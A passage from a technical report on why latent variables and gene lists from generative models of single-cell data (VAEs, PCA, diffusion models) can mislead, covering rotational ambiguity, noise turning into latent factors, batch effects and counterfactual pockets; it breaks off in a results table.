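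A non-linear decoder also allows changes to the latent space that a linear one does not. Suppose we rotate each point in a two-dimensional latent space about the origin, by an angle that grows with the point's distance from the origin. The latent values still follow a standard normal distribution, but straight lines through the origin become spirals. A neural network decoder can undo the rotation and generate the same cells.

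Choosing a different prior doesn't help. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any prior that has a density and makes two or more latent variables independent, infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve the prior while making every new variable depend on every old one. With a uniform prior, for example, we can convert each variable to a normal one, rotate them together, and convert the results back to uniform ones. They conclude that disentanglement without labels is impossible unless the analyst makes assumptions about both the model and the data. They add that it may still work in practice, since real data may have structure that suits those assumptions.

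### How VAE training picks a direction

The encoder usually determines which of the equally good fits a VAE learns. In most VAEs, it gives each latent variable its own standard deviation but can't represent correlations between the variables. In the example above, with a noise variance of 1, the remaining uncertainty about a cell's two latent values has variances of 0.1 and 0.5 and no correlation under $W$. Under $W'$, both variances are 0.3 and the correlation is 2/3. The encoder can match the first distribution exactly but not the second, which lowers the ELBO for $W'$ by $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.8 \approx 0.29$ per cell, although the likelihood is the same.

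*Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports the same pattern for factor analysis, a close relative of probabilistic PCA. Rotating the loadings leaves the likelihood unchanged but changes the ELBO, which equals the likelihood when the columns are perpendicular. Lucas and colleagues proved that the best linear VAE has the scaled principal components as its loadings if the data's variances along those components differ. If the loadings were 2 and 2 instead of 3 and 1, every rotation would have the same ELBO and the ambiguity would remain.

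Rolínek and colleagues extended the explanation to non-linear decoders. The decoder receives latent values with the encoder's noise added, and this noise harms the reconstruction least when the latent variables change the output in perpendicular directions. The paper's title calls this an accident because researchers presumably left correlations out of the noise for computational convenience.

This preference depends on how much the data vary in each direction, not on what that direction means. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) slightly altered standard image data sets, changing the pattern of variance but keeping the factors the same. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a different kind of method did as well as before. We have no general reason to expect biological processes to line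 up with the directions of variance in a gene table.

A more flexible encoder can remove the preference altogether. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) finds that disentanglement rises with β for encoders without correlations but not for those with them. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) likewise explains that a more flexible encoder no longer pushes the decoder towards perpendicular directions. Such an encoder can also raise the ELBO by bringing it closer to the likelihood. An analyst who picks the model with the highest ELBO may therefore pick one whose individual latent variables are more arbitrary.

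### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also measured how much the outcome depends on chance. They trained six kinds of VAE designed for disentanglement, including the β-VAE, on seven image datasets with known factors, using six regularization strengths for each kind. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They then scored the resulting 12,600 models with six measures of disentanglement.

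The choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. The objective and its strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. In many cases, a lucky run with a bad setting beat an unlucky run with a good one.

The most direct way to test the flexibility argument's first premise is to check whether better-performing runs are also better disentangled. Locatello and colleagues compared disentanglement scores with reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO, all of which an analyst can compute without knowing the true factors. They found some correlations but no consistent pattern, and concluded that using these measures to select disentangled models is unlikely to work.

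They also chose the settings on one data set with known factors and used them on another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the data set stayed the same. When the measure of disentanglement changed as well, the figure fell to 54.9%, barely above chance.

Analysts usually read the encoder's means. In most of the methods, a stronger constraint made randomly drawn latent values less correlated but the means more correlated. A method can therefore satisfy its objective without giving the analyst separate variables to interpret.

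All of these data sets consist of images, most of them artificial, and every model had ten latent variables and the same network design, so the percentages may be quite different for gene expression. But the large effect of the random seed is another possible reason why Treppner and colleagues' two gene lists did not overlap.

### Models that leave their latent variables unused

A rotation changes what each latent variable means but keeps the information they hold together. Models with nearly equal scores can also differ in how much information they store in their latent variables. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, explain this by splitting the objective into two parts:

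$$\text{ELBO} = -(D + R).$$

The distortion $D$ is the average reconstruction term with its sign reversed, and the rate $R$ is the average KL term. If $H$ is the entropy of the data, which is fixed, and $I$ the mutual information between the data and the latent variables, then

$$H - D \le I \le R.$$

When a model's rate is near zero, its latent variables carry almost no information about the data. The model can still reach the best possible ELBO if its decoder is powerful enough to model the data without them, because the ELBO depends only on the sum of the distortion $D$ and the rate $R$.

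Alemi and colleagues trained 12 VAE designs on handwritten digits. The table shows one of these designs at three values of β.

| β | Rate | Distortion | ELBO | Reconstructions | Generated digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | Unrelated to the input | Good |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | Same digit and stroke width, different details | Very good |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Nearly perfect | Very poor |

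The first two models differ by only 0.3 in ELBO, but the first produced a 3 when given an 8, and an analyst could learn nothing from its latent variables. The third has by far the lowest reconstruction error but by far the worst ELBO, so ranking the models by reconstruction error instead of ELBO reverses the order. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, 14 models had an ELBO within about 0.8 of the best, but their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92.

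In a simulation, Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden variable with two values, one of which occurred 70% of the time. A VAE trained on the ELBO matched the data distribution perfectly but had a rate of only 0.0002, and its latent space mixed the two groups completely. They also trained the same model to reach a rate of 0.5, the true amount of information in the hidden variable. This version matched the data equally well and recovered the two groups in roughly the right proportions. Dozens of runs with different starting weights gave essentially the same results. With real data, however, nobody knows the right rate in advance.

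This problem is less severe for most models of gene expression. The powerful decoders in these experiments generate an image pixel by pixel, so they can learn how pixels depend on each other without using latent variables. scVI's decoder draws each gene's count independently, given the cell's latent values and sequencing depth. If it ignored the latent variables, it would miss most of the correlations between genes, and its likelihood would fall. Simple decoders in Alemi and colleagues' experiments likewise did badly at the lowest rates.

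### Which model is best depends on the measure

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show that likelihood and sample quality can be almost unrelated when the data have many variables. They take a good model $p$ and mix it with a generator of pure noise, $q$:

$$0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x).$$

On average, 99 of every 100 samples from this mixture are noise. But the log-likelihood of an image falls by at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, which is small because log-likelihoods for images with 32 by 32 pixels can differ by thousands between models. Conversely, a program that stores the training images and returns them with imperceptible noise produces convincing samples but gives new images a very low likelihood.

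The mixture would affect some post-hoc methods much more than others. For a real image, $p$ is so much more probable than $q$ that the mixture leads to nearly the same conclusions as $p$ alone. A method that starts from real cells would also be barely affected. But Hess and colleagues' log-linear method works on synthetic cells, 99% of which would be noise. The analyst therefore has to know how they will interpret the model before they can choose a suitable performance measure, which contradicts the first premise.

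Different training objectives also lead to different errors when no model in the chosen class fits the data perfectly. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to data with several clusters. Maximising the likelihood gave a wide curve that covered all the clusters and the empty space between them, while two other objectives, one of them related to the objective of GANs, gave a narrow curve on one cluster. In a cell table, the first error would produce cells of no real type, and the second would leave out whole cell types.

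Substitutes for likelihood can be even less reliable. When a model's likelihood is hard to compute, researchers can place a small bell curve on each of its samples and calculate the likelihood of test data under the sum of these curves. In a comparison for handwritten digits, a GAN scored 225 by this method and samples from the true distribution scored 243. A simple model based on k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into clusters, scored higher than both, at 313. Human judgement isn't dependable either. *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (2024) reports that likelihood often fails to track human ratings of sample quality, and that people often disagree about which samples are better.

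### Conditions that make the latent variables identifiable

Researchers have responded to the impossibility result by adding assumptions that rule out the alternatives. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the identifiable VAE (iVAE), which uses an additional observation $u$ about each data point, such as a class label or the time of measurement. For cells, $u$ could be the treatment they received. The prior becomes $p(z \mid u)$, and the latent variables must be independent within each value of $u$.

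For example, suppose the two latent variables each have variance 1 in untreated cells, but variances of 4 and 1 in treated cells. Rotating them by 45 degrees changes nothing in the untreated cells, but gives them a correlation of magnitude 0.6 in the treated cells. This contradicts the assumption of independence, so the analyst can rule out the rotated version. If the treatment only shifts the averages, the rotated variables remain independent in both groups and the analyst can't rule them out. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains for normally distributed latent variables in general when only the averages shift.

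Their main theorem also requires that different latent values give different expected outputs, that the noise is added to these outputs, and that $u$ takes enough values with sufficiently different effects. If there are $n$ latent variables and the distribution of each changes in $k$ ways, $u$ needs $nk + 1$ values. For example, if each value of $u$ is an experimental condition, ten latent variables whose means and variances both change require 21 conditions. An experiment with one treatment and one control has two.

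In simulations with 40 conditions and five latent variables, iVAE reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) above 0.95. MCC pairs each learned variable with a true one and averages the correlations. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the variables well. After publication, Khemakhem and colleagues found an error in their proof for discrete data and withdrew that claim. Their experiments suggest that the method can still work on such data, but the theorem does not cover gene counts, which are discrete. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) still builds on this line of theory to model cells.

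A sparse decoder can identify the latent variables without extra observations. In the rotation example, $W$ has two non-zero loadings and $W'$ has four, so a preference for zeros selects $W$. Moran and colleagues use the term "anchor features" for genes that depend on a single latent variable. These genes can be detected from the data's covariance, so the analyst doesn't need to know them beforehand. Their proof also allows the true latent variables to be correlated, which is realistic for processes in a cell. But it doesn't apply if a process has no anchors because all its genes also take part in other processes. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) also relies on sparse connections, in models with several layers of discrete latent variables.

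### Whether the conditions hold in practice

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a real optical experiment to test three methods that come with identifiability guarantees. A camera photographs a light source through two polarising filters, and the experimenter controls five factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A simple network trained with the true values could recover all five factors from the photographs, so the photographs contained the necessary information.

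One of the methods learns by comparing data from different interventions. With 60,000 photographs, it reached an MCC of only 0.285, and its estimates of how the factors affect one another varied widely across five runs. It scored 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator of the same experiment. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to measurement noise. The amount of noise in this system depends on the filter angles, so it isn't simply added to the image. Gene counts depart from the theory in a similar way, because their noise grows with expression.

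Another method, which combines several kinds of measurement, failed to separate the two filter angles. But violated assumptions do not explain every failure, because most of the methods also failed on the simulated data. Gamella and colleagues treat this as a reproducibility problem. They also suggest that a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on more complex ones, while success on the simple one would guarantee little.

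*CausalVerse* (2025) deliberately tests methods on simulated scenes that violate some of the methods' assumptions. Contrastive learning had an average $R^2$ of 0.97 but an MCC of 0.43. Its latent variables together predicted the true factors almost perfectly, but individual variables did not match individual factors well. This resembles the rotation example, although the method is designed to recover groups of factors rather than single ones.

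The measures behind such results are also unreliable. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial representations designed to have a known relation to the true factors. When the true factors were strongly correlated, MCC rose to as much as 0.97 even though the representation mixed them. The DCI score, which Ross and colleagues used in their study of sliders, indicated perfect disentanglement after nine of ten factors had been removed. Random numbers also scored higher on all the measures when there were many learned variables relative to the number of samples.

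Sometimes more than one set of factors is correct. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit in which temperature determines the resistance, and resistance and current determine the voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A model that recovers temperature and current is as correct as one that recovers all four. The activities of pathways that regulate one another may be redundant in the same way.

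*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) proves an identifiability theorem, but explains that the assumptions behind such theorems describe what is achievable in principle, not how training behaves in practice. An analyst can use identifiability theorems to see which assumptions to check, but the tests of 2025 and 2026 give little reason to expect those assumptions to hold in a given gene table.

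### Which interpretations a rotation changes

The rotation problem affects some built-in methods as much as post-hoc ones. LDVAE combines a linear decoder with a standard normal prior, so its loadings can rotate just as they do in probabilistic PCA. The softmax and the rescaling do not prevent this, because they come after the multiplication by $W$. An analyst can read LDVAE's matrix exactly, but the choice of that matrix over its rotations depends mainly on the form of the encoder. VEGA's mask rules out most rotations, since mixing two pathways would require weights that the mask sets to zero.

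Any post-hoc score for a single latent variable, including gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values, changes when the latent space is rotated. But a direction computed from labels, such as the one from untreated to treated cells, rotates with the latent space, and the decoder still turns it into the same change in gene expression. This doesn't hold for curved transformations like the spiral, because a straight line in one latent space is then a curve in the other.

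## How noise becomes a latent variable

The rotation problem would remain even with unlimited, perfectly measured data. Real datasets contain a limited number of imperfectly measured cells, so a model can also learn latent variables that reflect no biological process. Treppner and colleagues attribute this risk to "uncontrollable noise", which covers two kinds of variation. Testing a model on new cells will usually expose one kind, but the other may still mislead the analyst.

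### Sampling noise, technical noise and structure

We can distinguish them by imagining that we collect the data again. Suppose 50 genes rise and fall together across the cells in a dataset.

| Origin of the pattern | New cells, same procedure | New cells, different procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Disappears | Disappears |
| Technical noise | Returns | Disappears |
| Structure | Returns | Returns |

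Sampling noise comes from chance, such as which molecules the procedure happens to capture. Technical noise includes batch effects. Papers do not always use the terms this way. Treppner and colleagues write that the Poisson distribution describes "technical noise" well, but they mean the random variation in counting molecules, which this report calls sampling noise.

An artifact is a pattern in a trained model or its explanation, and it can arise without any noise in the data. Lopez and colleagues mention a generator trained on drawings that each contained exactly six coloured dots. The drawings it produced had varying numbers of dots, so the model introduced variation that was absent from the training data.

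The cell cycle is a harder case. Dividing cells turn on many genes together, regardless of the measurement method, so Lopez and colleagues list the cell cycle among the biological sources of variation. But a latent variable for cell division may make it harder for an analyst to sort immune cells into types, while the same variable could be the main result in a study of tumour growth. Whether the cell cycle counts as structure depends on the process under study, but in both studies an analyst who removes it is removing biological variation rather than noise.

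Some variation is biological in one sense and technical in another. Laboratories often use enzymes to separate a tissue into single cells, and some cells respond by turning on stress genes. The RNA is real and the counts may be accurate, but the procedure caused the response, so it could disappear under a different procedure. Sequencing depth is also ambiguous, because larger cells tend to contain more RNA. Lopez and colleagues treat depth as a technical factor, but a cell's total count also partly reflects its size. They add that researchers generally can't determine how much every source of variation contributes without an experiment designed for that purpose, largely because the sources can coincide.

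### A large component made of pure noise

Statisticians use the spiked covariance model to study sampling noise in PCA. *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) describes this model as noise with equal variance in every direction, plus a few directions of real variation. Probabilistic PCA has the same form.

Take a table with $n$ cells and $p$ genes, and let $c = p/n$. The noise has variance 1, and one real factor adds variance $\theta$ along its own direction. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, gives formulas for the first principal component when both $n$ and $p$ are large. Its variance in the sample is

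$$\lambda = \begin{cases} (1+\sqrt{c})^2 & \text{if } \theta \le \sqrt{c},\\[2pt] (1+\theta)\left(1+\dfrac{c}{\theta}\right) & \text{if } \theta > \sqrt{c}, \end{cases}$$

and its squared alignment with the real factor is

$$R^2 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \theta \le \sqrt{c},\\[2pt] \dfrac{\theta^2 - c}{\theta^2 + c\,\theta} & \text{if } \theta > \sqrt{c}. \end{cases}$$

The squared alignment is 1 if the component points exactly along the factor and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

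A table of 500 cells and 2,000 genes has $c = 4$. If the data contain no real factor, every direction has a true variance of 1, yet the first component has a sample variance of about $(1+2)^2 = 9$. PCA picks the direction in which these particular cells spread out most, and with 2,000 dimensions to search, it finds one with a large spread by chance. An analyst can estimate this noise level for a real table by shuffling each gene's values separately across the cells.

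A real factor can be detected in the first component only if the variance it adds exceeds the threshold of $\sqrt{c} = \sqrt{4} = 2$. If a factor adds 1.5, the first component's variance stays at about 9, the maximum expected by chance, and its direction is unrelated to the factor. A factor that adds 4 raises that variance to 10, but its squared alignment with the component is only 0.375. With 8,000 cells instead of 500, $c$ falls to 0.25 and the squared alignments for the two factors rise to about 0.76 and 0.93.

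*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) names three such effects, all of which appear in this example. Eigenvalue spreading means the sample variances differ although the true ones are equal. Here, 1,500 directions have a sample variance of zero because 500 cells can't span 2,000 dimensions, and the others range from about 1 to 9. Eigenvalue bias means the sample variance is wrong on average, as when the true variance of 5 along the stronger factor appears as 10. Eigenvector inconsistency means the estimated direction stays wrong even in very large tables if the number of genes grows in proportion to the number of cells. Johnstone and Lu proved in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (2009) that PCA recovers the true direction in the limit only if the number of variables becomes negligible compared with the number of samples.

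Mathematicians have proved the threshold, though not every proof covers this example. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2008) proves it for complex-valued normal data with at least as many samples as variables, and conjectures that it also holds for real-valued data. The theorem in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) also covers real-valued data with more variables than samples, and the data need not be normal. That paper reports that Debashis Paul independently found the same limits for real normal data with more samples than variables.

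These limits are for infinitely large tables, but they are good approximations at realistic sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 samples with 2,000 variables, in which two directions had true variances of 3 and 4. The formula predicts sample variances of 6 and 6.67, and they observed 5.85 and 6.40. Nadler adds that the threshold is not perfectly sharp in a finite table. Still, when the largest variance due to noise exceeds the variance due to the factor, the first component can suddenly lose the factor and jump to a random direction.

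For Treppner and colleagues' table of 7,480 cells and 2,000 genes, the threshold would be about 0.52, so sampling noise is a much smaller problem there. Rare cell types could still be missed. A type making up 1% of the cells adds a variance of about 0.01 for each gene it shifts by one standard deviation, so it would need to shift more than 50 genes by that much to cross the threshold. These numbers are only a guide, because the noise in gene counts differs between genes and grows with expression.

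### What the gene list looks like

Suppose the factor that adds a variance of 4 consists of 100 genes with a loading of 0.2 each (100 × 0.2² = 4). With 500 cells, the estimated factor aligns poorly with the true one, but about 80 of the 100 genes with the largest estimated loadings would still belong to the true factor. This is because the estimation error spreads over all 2,000 genes and adds only a little to each, while the factor is concentrated in 100.

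The first component of pure noise also has top genes. Its largest loading would be about three and a half times the typical loading, which is roughly how far the real genes stand out from the error in the first case. An analyst who reads only the top few genes could therefore find both lists convincing. A plot of all the loadings would be more informative, because about 100 genes stand out when the factor is real and only a few do when it is noise.

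Johnstone and Lu recommend reducing the number of variables before running PCA. In one simulation, they drew 1,024 noisy curves that varied along a three-peaked curve, and measured each at 2,048 points. Ordinary PCA found the peaks but left visible noise between them. They then expressed the curves as sums of wavelets, which are localised waves, and ran PCA on only the 372 coefficients that varied most. This reduced the error about thirteenfold.

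The method worked because a few wavelets contained nearly all the real variation. It would not find the 100 genes in the example above. Each of them has a variance of 1.04 instead of 1, while chance alone changes a gene's sample variance by about 0.06 in a table of 500 cells. Choosing the most variable genes, a common first step in single-cell analysis, therefore helps with strong factors but not with a weak one spread over many genes.

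### What held-out cells reveal

A model fitted to the 500 cells of pure noise would assign a variance of 9 to the direction of the first component. We can compare it with a model that assigns a variance of 1 to every direction. If new cells have a variance of $v$ along that direction, the first model's average gain in log-likelihood per cell is

$$G(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{9}\right) - \ln 9\right],$$

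measured in nats, the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms. In the training cells, $v$ is 9 and the model gains about 2.9 nats per cell. In held-out cells, $v$ is 1 and it loses about 0.65 nats. Held-out likelihood therefore exposes the false factor.

Now suppose the laboratory processed half of the cells on another day, which shifted every gene slightly. A difference of 0.13 standard deviations per gene between the two days is enough to give one direction a variance of 9. With 250 cells from each day, an analyst could hardly distinguish this difference from chance in any single gene. But held-out cells from the same two days also have a variance of 9 in that direction. Modelling it gains 2.9 nats per cell if the direction is known exactly, and still about 1.5 nats if it has to be estimated from 500 cells.

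Choosing the model with the best held-out likelihood thus protects an analyst fairly well against sampling noise, but it tends to favor models that have learned the batch effect, because they predict cells from this experiment better. This is a serious problem for the flexibility argument, because learning this technical noise improves a model's ranking but would later spoil its interpretation.

Selecting factors by held-out likelihood can also discard real ones. The table shows the same calculation for a first component whose variance and direction come from the training cells.

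| Variance added by the real factor | Training cells | Variance in training cells | Variance in new cells | Held-out gain per cell (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 1.5 | 500 | 9 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 500 | 10 | 2.5 | −0.03 |
| None | 8,000 | 2.25 | 1 | −0.13 |
| 1.5 | 8,000 | 2.92 | 2.14 | +0.17 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 5.31 | 4.71 | +1.08 |

With 500 cells, the model that includes the stronger factor does slightly worse than the one without it, although the factor is real and partly correct. This is because its fitted variance in that direction is far too high. Reducing that variance from 10 to 2.5 would gain the model about 0.29 nats per cell.

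To detect a batch effect, the analyst can hold out a whole batch or, better, all the cells from another laboratory. If the effect does not recur there, the variance in that direction is 1 and the model again loses 0.65 nats. The test can miss technical noise shared by laboratories that use the same equipment. Real biology may also differ between the laboratories' patients, so a factor that fails to recur is suspect but not necessarily false.

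### The same errors in a variational autoencoder

Lucas and colleagues proved that a linear VAE has the same optimum as probabilistic PCA, so it would learn the same false factor from the 500 noise cells. A common check for unused latent variables looks for a KL term near zero. It would not flag this factor, whose KL term would average $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.1$ nats in the training cells.

A better check compares the variance of the encoder's means between training cells and held-out cells for each latent variable. For the false factor, this variance would be about 0.89 in training cells and 0.10 in held-out cells. A batch effect that gives the direction a variance of 9 in both sets would produce 0.89 in both. The comparison would therefore miss such a batch effect, as held-out likelihood does, but it shows which latent variable is at fault. A large drop doesn't prove that a variable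 is pure noise, since the variance for the real factor with an alignment of 0.375 would also drop, from 0.90 to about 0.23.

Posterior collapse can be useful when the ignored direction is noise. With a fixed noise variance of 1, a linear β-VAE drops every direction whose sample variance is below $\beta$. With 500 cells, $\beta$ must therefore lie between 9 and 10 to remove the false factor and keep the real factor that adds 4 to the variance. With 8,000 cells, the range widens to between 2.25 and 5.31, so more data make a suitable $\beta$ much easier to find.

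These formulas don't apply to a non-linear decoder, which can fit noise along curves as well as straight lines. Treppner and colleagues warn that autoencoders usually have many more parameters than observations and so tend to overfit. They call dropout, which VEGA also uses, a popular remedy. Dropout randomly switches off units, which makes it harder for the network to rely on accidental details of a few cells. It offers little protection against a batch effect that shifts thousands of genes, because the remaining units still carry the same information.

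The encoder can overfit too. A VAE may score badly on held-out cells because the encoder places them poorly, even if the decoder has learned the right relationship between latent variables and genes. To check for this, the analyst can freeze the decoder, retrain the encoder on the held-out cells and compute the ELBO again. If the ELBO recovers, the encoder was probably the problem, and a gene list taken from the decoder may still be sound.

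### When a model memorises its training data

A model can even store individual training examples. A linear decoder with 500 latent variables can reconstruct 500 cells perfectly, including every chance fluctuation in their counts.

Diffusion models have a similar problem. During training, the network receives a noisy copy of a cell and has to recover the original. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training cells, $y$ the noisy copy and $s$ the standard deviation of the added noise. The function with the lowest possible squared error on this task is

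$$D^*(y) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert y - x_i\rVert^2 / 2s^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert y - x_j\rVert^2 / 2s^2\right)},$$

which is an average of the training cells that gives more weight to those closer to $y$.

With 2,000 independent genes of variance 1, the squared distance between two cells is about 4,000. Even if the added noise has five times the standard deviation of the data, nearly all the weight falls on the cell the noisy copy came from. A model that used this function to remove noise step by step would therefore reproduce training cells. A diffusion model can generate new cells only because its network does not reach the minimum of its training objective, for example because the network is too small or training stops early. A lower training error can thus be a sign of memorisation, so the analyst needs to measure the error on held-out cells.

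A diffusion model can also learn a false factor without copying any cell. Along the direction with sample variance 9, a linear denoiser trained on the 500 noise cells with $s = 1$ keeps $9/(9+1) = 90\%$ of a cell's deviation from the average, although the correct share is 50%. Its mean squared error in that direction is 0.90 on training cells, compared with 2.50 for the correct denoiser. On new cells, its error is higher than the correct denoiser's, at 0.82 compared with 0.50. If a batch effect gives new cells a variance of 9 as well, the denoiser that keeps 90% is better on them too. So held-out denoising error has the same strengths and weaknesses as held-out likelihood.

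Memorisation makes the usual explanations meaningless, because changing a latent variable may only move the generator's output from one memorised cell to another. The genes that change are then the ones that happen to differ between the two cells, and many of these differences are counting noise. To look for memorisation, an analyst can compare the distance from each generated cell to its nearest training cell with the same distance for held-out cells. Generated cells that lie much closer are probably copies. However, a model with a single false factor would pass this test, because it produces new combinations of the factor and random noise.

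### Count distributions

Analysts can also build assumptions about noise into the model. If they assume the noise is normally distributed, a flexible decoder can raise the likelihood without limit by reproducing a training cell exactly and shrinking the noise variance towards zero. A count distribution keeps the likelihood bounded, because the probability of a count can't exceed 1.

The choice of count distribution determines how much the model gains by fitting a fluctuation. Suppose a gene has a true mean of 3 and a cell happens to have a count of 5. Raising the predicted mean from 3 to 5 increases the log-likelihood by about 0.55 nats under a Poisson distribution, but by only 0.12 under a negative binomial with dispersion parameter $\theta_g = 1$. In the earlier example, placing a cell at 2 on a latent variable added a penalty of 2.3 nats. Offsetting that penalty would take five such genes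 under the Poisson distribution and 20 under the negative binomial.

The same mechanism can hide real signal, since a count of 5 may also mean that the cell belongs to a different type. Treppner and colleagues explain that counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows partly because of mixed cell populations and the cell cycle. The model can account for this extra variation with either a latent variable or a wider distribution for each gene. A wider distribution can't explain why genes vary together, so the model will usually still use a latent variable for a program of several hundred genes, but it may not use one for a rare cell type that differs in only a few genes.

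scVI can also include a zero-inflation term, which adds extra zeros for molecules that were present but went undetected. Imagine a gene with a count of zero in half of the cells and an average of about 3 in the others. The model can treat most of these zeros as failed measurements, or it can learn that half of the cells don't use the gene. That gene's counts alone can't settle the question, although other genes that switch off in the same cells would support the second explanation. A noise model doesn't rule out false patterns either, and Treppner and colleagues cite evidence that scVI often identifies genes as co-expressed when they are not.

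### Batch covariates

When technical noise has a known source, the analyst can give the decoder each cell's batch label. The decoder then models $p_\theta(x \mid z, b)$, where $b$ is the batch, and no longer needs a latent variable to represent the difference between batches. In the two-day example, the label would account for the shift, so the model would not need to learn the factor with variance 9.

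Removing technical differences between data sets can make real patterns easier to find. Treppner and colleagues describe a study of developing fat cells that combined measurements of whole cells and of cell nuclei. After using scVI to remove these differences, the researchers found cell populations shared by both data sets that they could not detect otherwise.

A batch label also removes any biology that coincides with the batch. Suppose a disease raises a gene program's activity from 0 to 2, the processing day has no effect, and equal numbers of cells are processed on Monday and Tuesday. If 80% of Monday's cells but only 20% of Tuesday's come from patients, the average activity is 1.6 on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday. Subtracting each day's average reduces the difference between patients and healthy people from 2 to 1.28. If all of Monday's cells came from patients and all of Tuesday's from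 healthy people, the difference would disappear.

scVI doesn't simply subtract averages, but its prior assumes that latent values have the same distribution in every batch. This assumption is wrong when the batches contain different proportions of patients, so the model may treat some of the disease's effect as a batch effect. Lopez and colleagues also describe methods that add an explicit penalty for dependence between the latent variables and nuisance factors. They caution that the strength of this penalty is hard to choose in biology, because some nuisance factors coincide with biological differences. The best solution is to process cells from patients and healthy people together on each day. No adjustment can separate the two effects afterwards if they coincide perfectly.

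Batch labels also cover only what the laboratory recorded. Lopez and colleagues cite the share of RNA captured from each cell as a technical factor that researchers do not observe directly. If this share varies within a batch, the label can't account for the variation.

### Background RNA

In methods that isolate cells in droplets, RNA from broken cells floats in the liquid and enters droplets along with intact cells. A T cell can then appear to use antibody genes that only B cells use. To account for this, a model can add a background term to the expected count:

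$$y_{ng} \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(s_n\,\mu_{ng} + b_n\,a_g).$$

Here $s_n\mu_{ng}$ is the expected contribution of cell $n$ to gene $g$, $b_n$ is the amount of background RNA in its droplet, and $a_g$ is the share of that RNA from gene $g$. The analyst can estimate these shares from droplets that contain no cell. Droplets with more background RNA have higher counts for all the genes abundant in it, and without the background term, the model may learn a latent variable for contamination.

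The background term can remove real expression if the model overestimates $b_n$. For example, suppose an antibody gene has an expected count of 3 in a cell, with 2 molecules from the background and 1 from the cell itself. If the model assigns all 3 to the background, its estimate of the cell's own expression of that gene will be zero. Genes that are abundant in the liquid are the most vulnerable to this error, and they often include the marker genes for the most common cell types.

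## Artifacts found in trained models and in their explanations

A generative model can in principle turn noise into a latent variable, but only experiments can show whether trained models do this and whether explanations repeat the error. Treppner and colleagues support their warning about noise with one citation, *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019). That paper studied classifiers and describes a problem other than noise.

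### Counterfactuals in regions without data

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's decision is a made-up case, close to the real one, that the classifier puts in a different class. For a patient whom a model calls ill, it would be a very similar imaginary patient whom the model calls healthy. Laugel and colleagues argue that such a case is useful only if it is connected to real data. They call a counterfactual $e$ justified if the classifier $f$ correctly classifies some training instance $a$ and a continuous path $h$ leads from $a$ to $e$ without leaving the predicted class:

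$$h(0) = a, \qquad h(1) = e, \qquad f(h(t)) = f(e) \ \text{ for all } t \in [0, 1].$$

A counterfactual is unjustified if no continuous path within the predicted class "healthy" connects it to a healthy training patient. In practice, Laugel and colleagues replace the continuous path with a chain of points in the same predicted class, each less than a small distance $\epsilon$ from the next.

They write that such pockets can arise when the classifier lacks robustness or has to classify points in a region that the training data do not cover. To illustrate this, they trained a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM) on two measurements of iris flowers. Both reached 78% accuracy on test data, yet the forest had a small pocket of one class inside another, and the SVM assigned a class to an area far from any flower in the data.

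Their Local Risk Assessment looks for pockets around an instance $x$:

1. The algorithm finds the training instance closest to $x$ that the classifier correctly puts in a different class, and takes a ball around $x$ that just reaches it.
2. It draws many random points in the ball and keeps those that the classifier assigns to that other class.
3. It links kept points that lie within $\epsilon$ of each other. Points linked to the training instance are justified.
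4. It extends the search outwards to further training instances, until every remaining cluster either connects to one or stops growing. Clusters that never connect are unjustified.

Laugel and colleagues trained classifiers on 70% of each data set and ran the test on the other 30%. The half-moons data are artificial, the Boston data concern house prices, and the recidivism data concern criminal defendants.

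| Data | Classifier | Instances with a pocket nearby | Average share of unjustified points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Random forest | 41% | probably 5% |
| Half-moons | Random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
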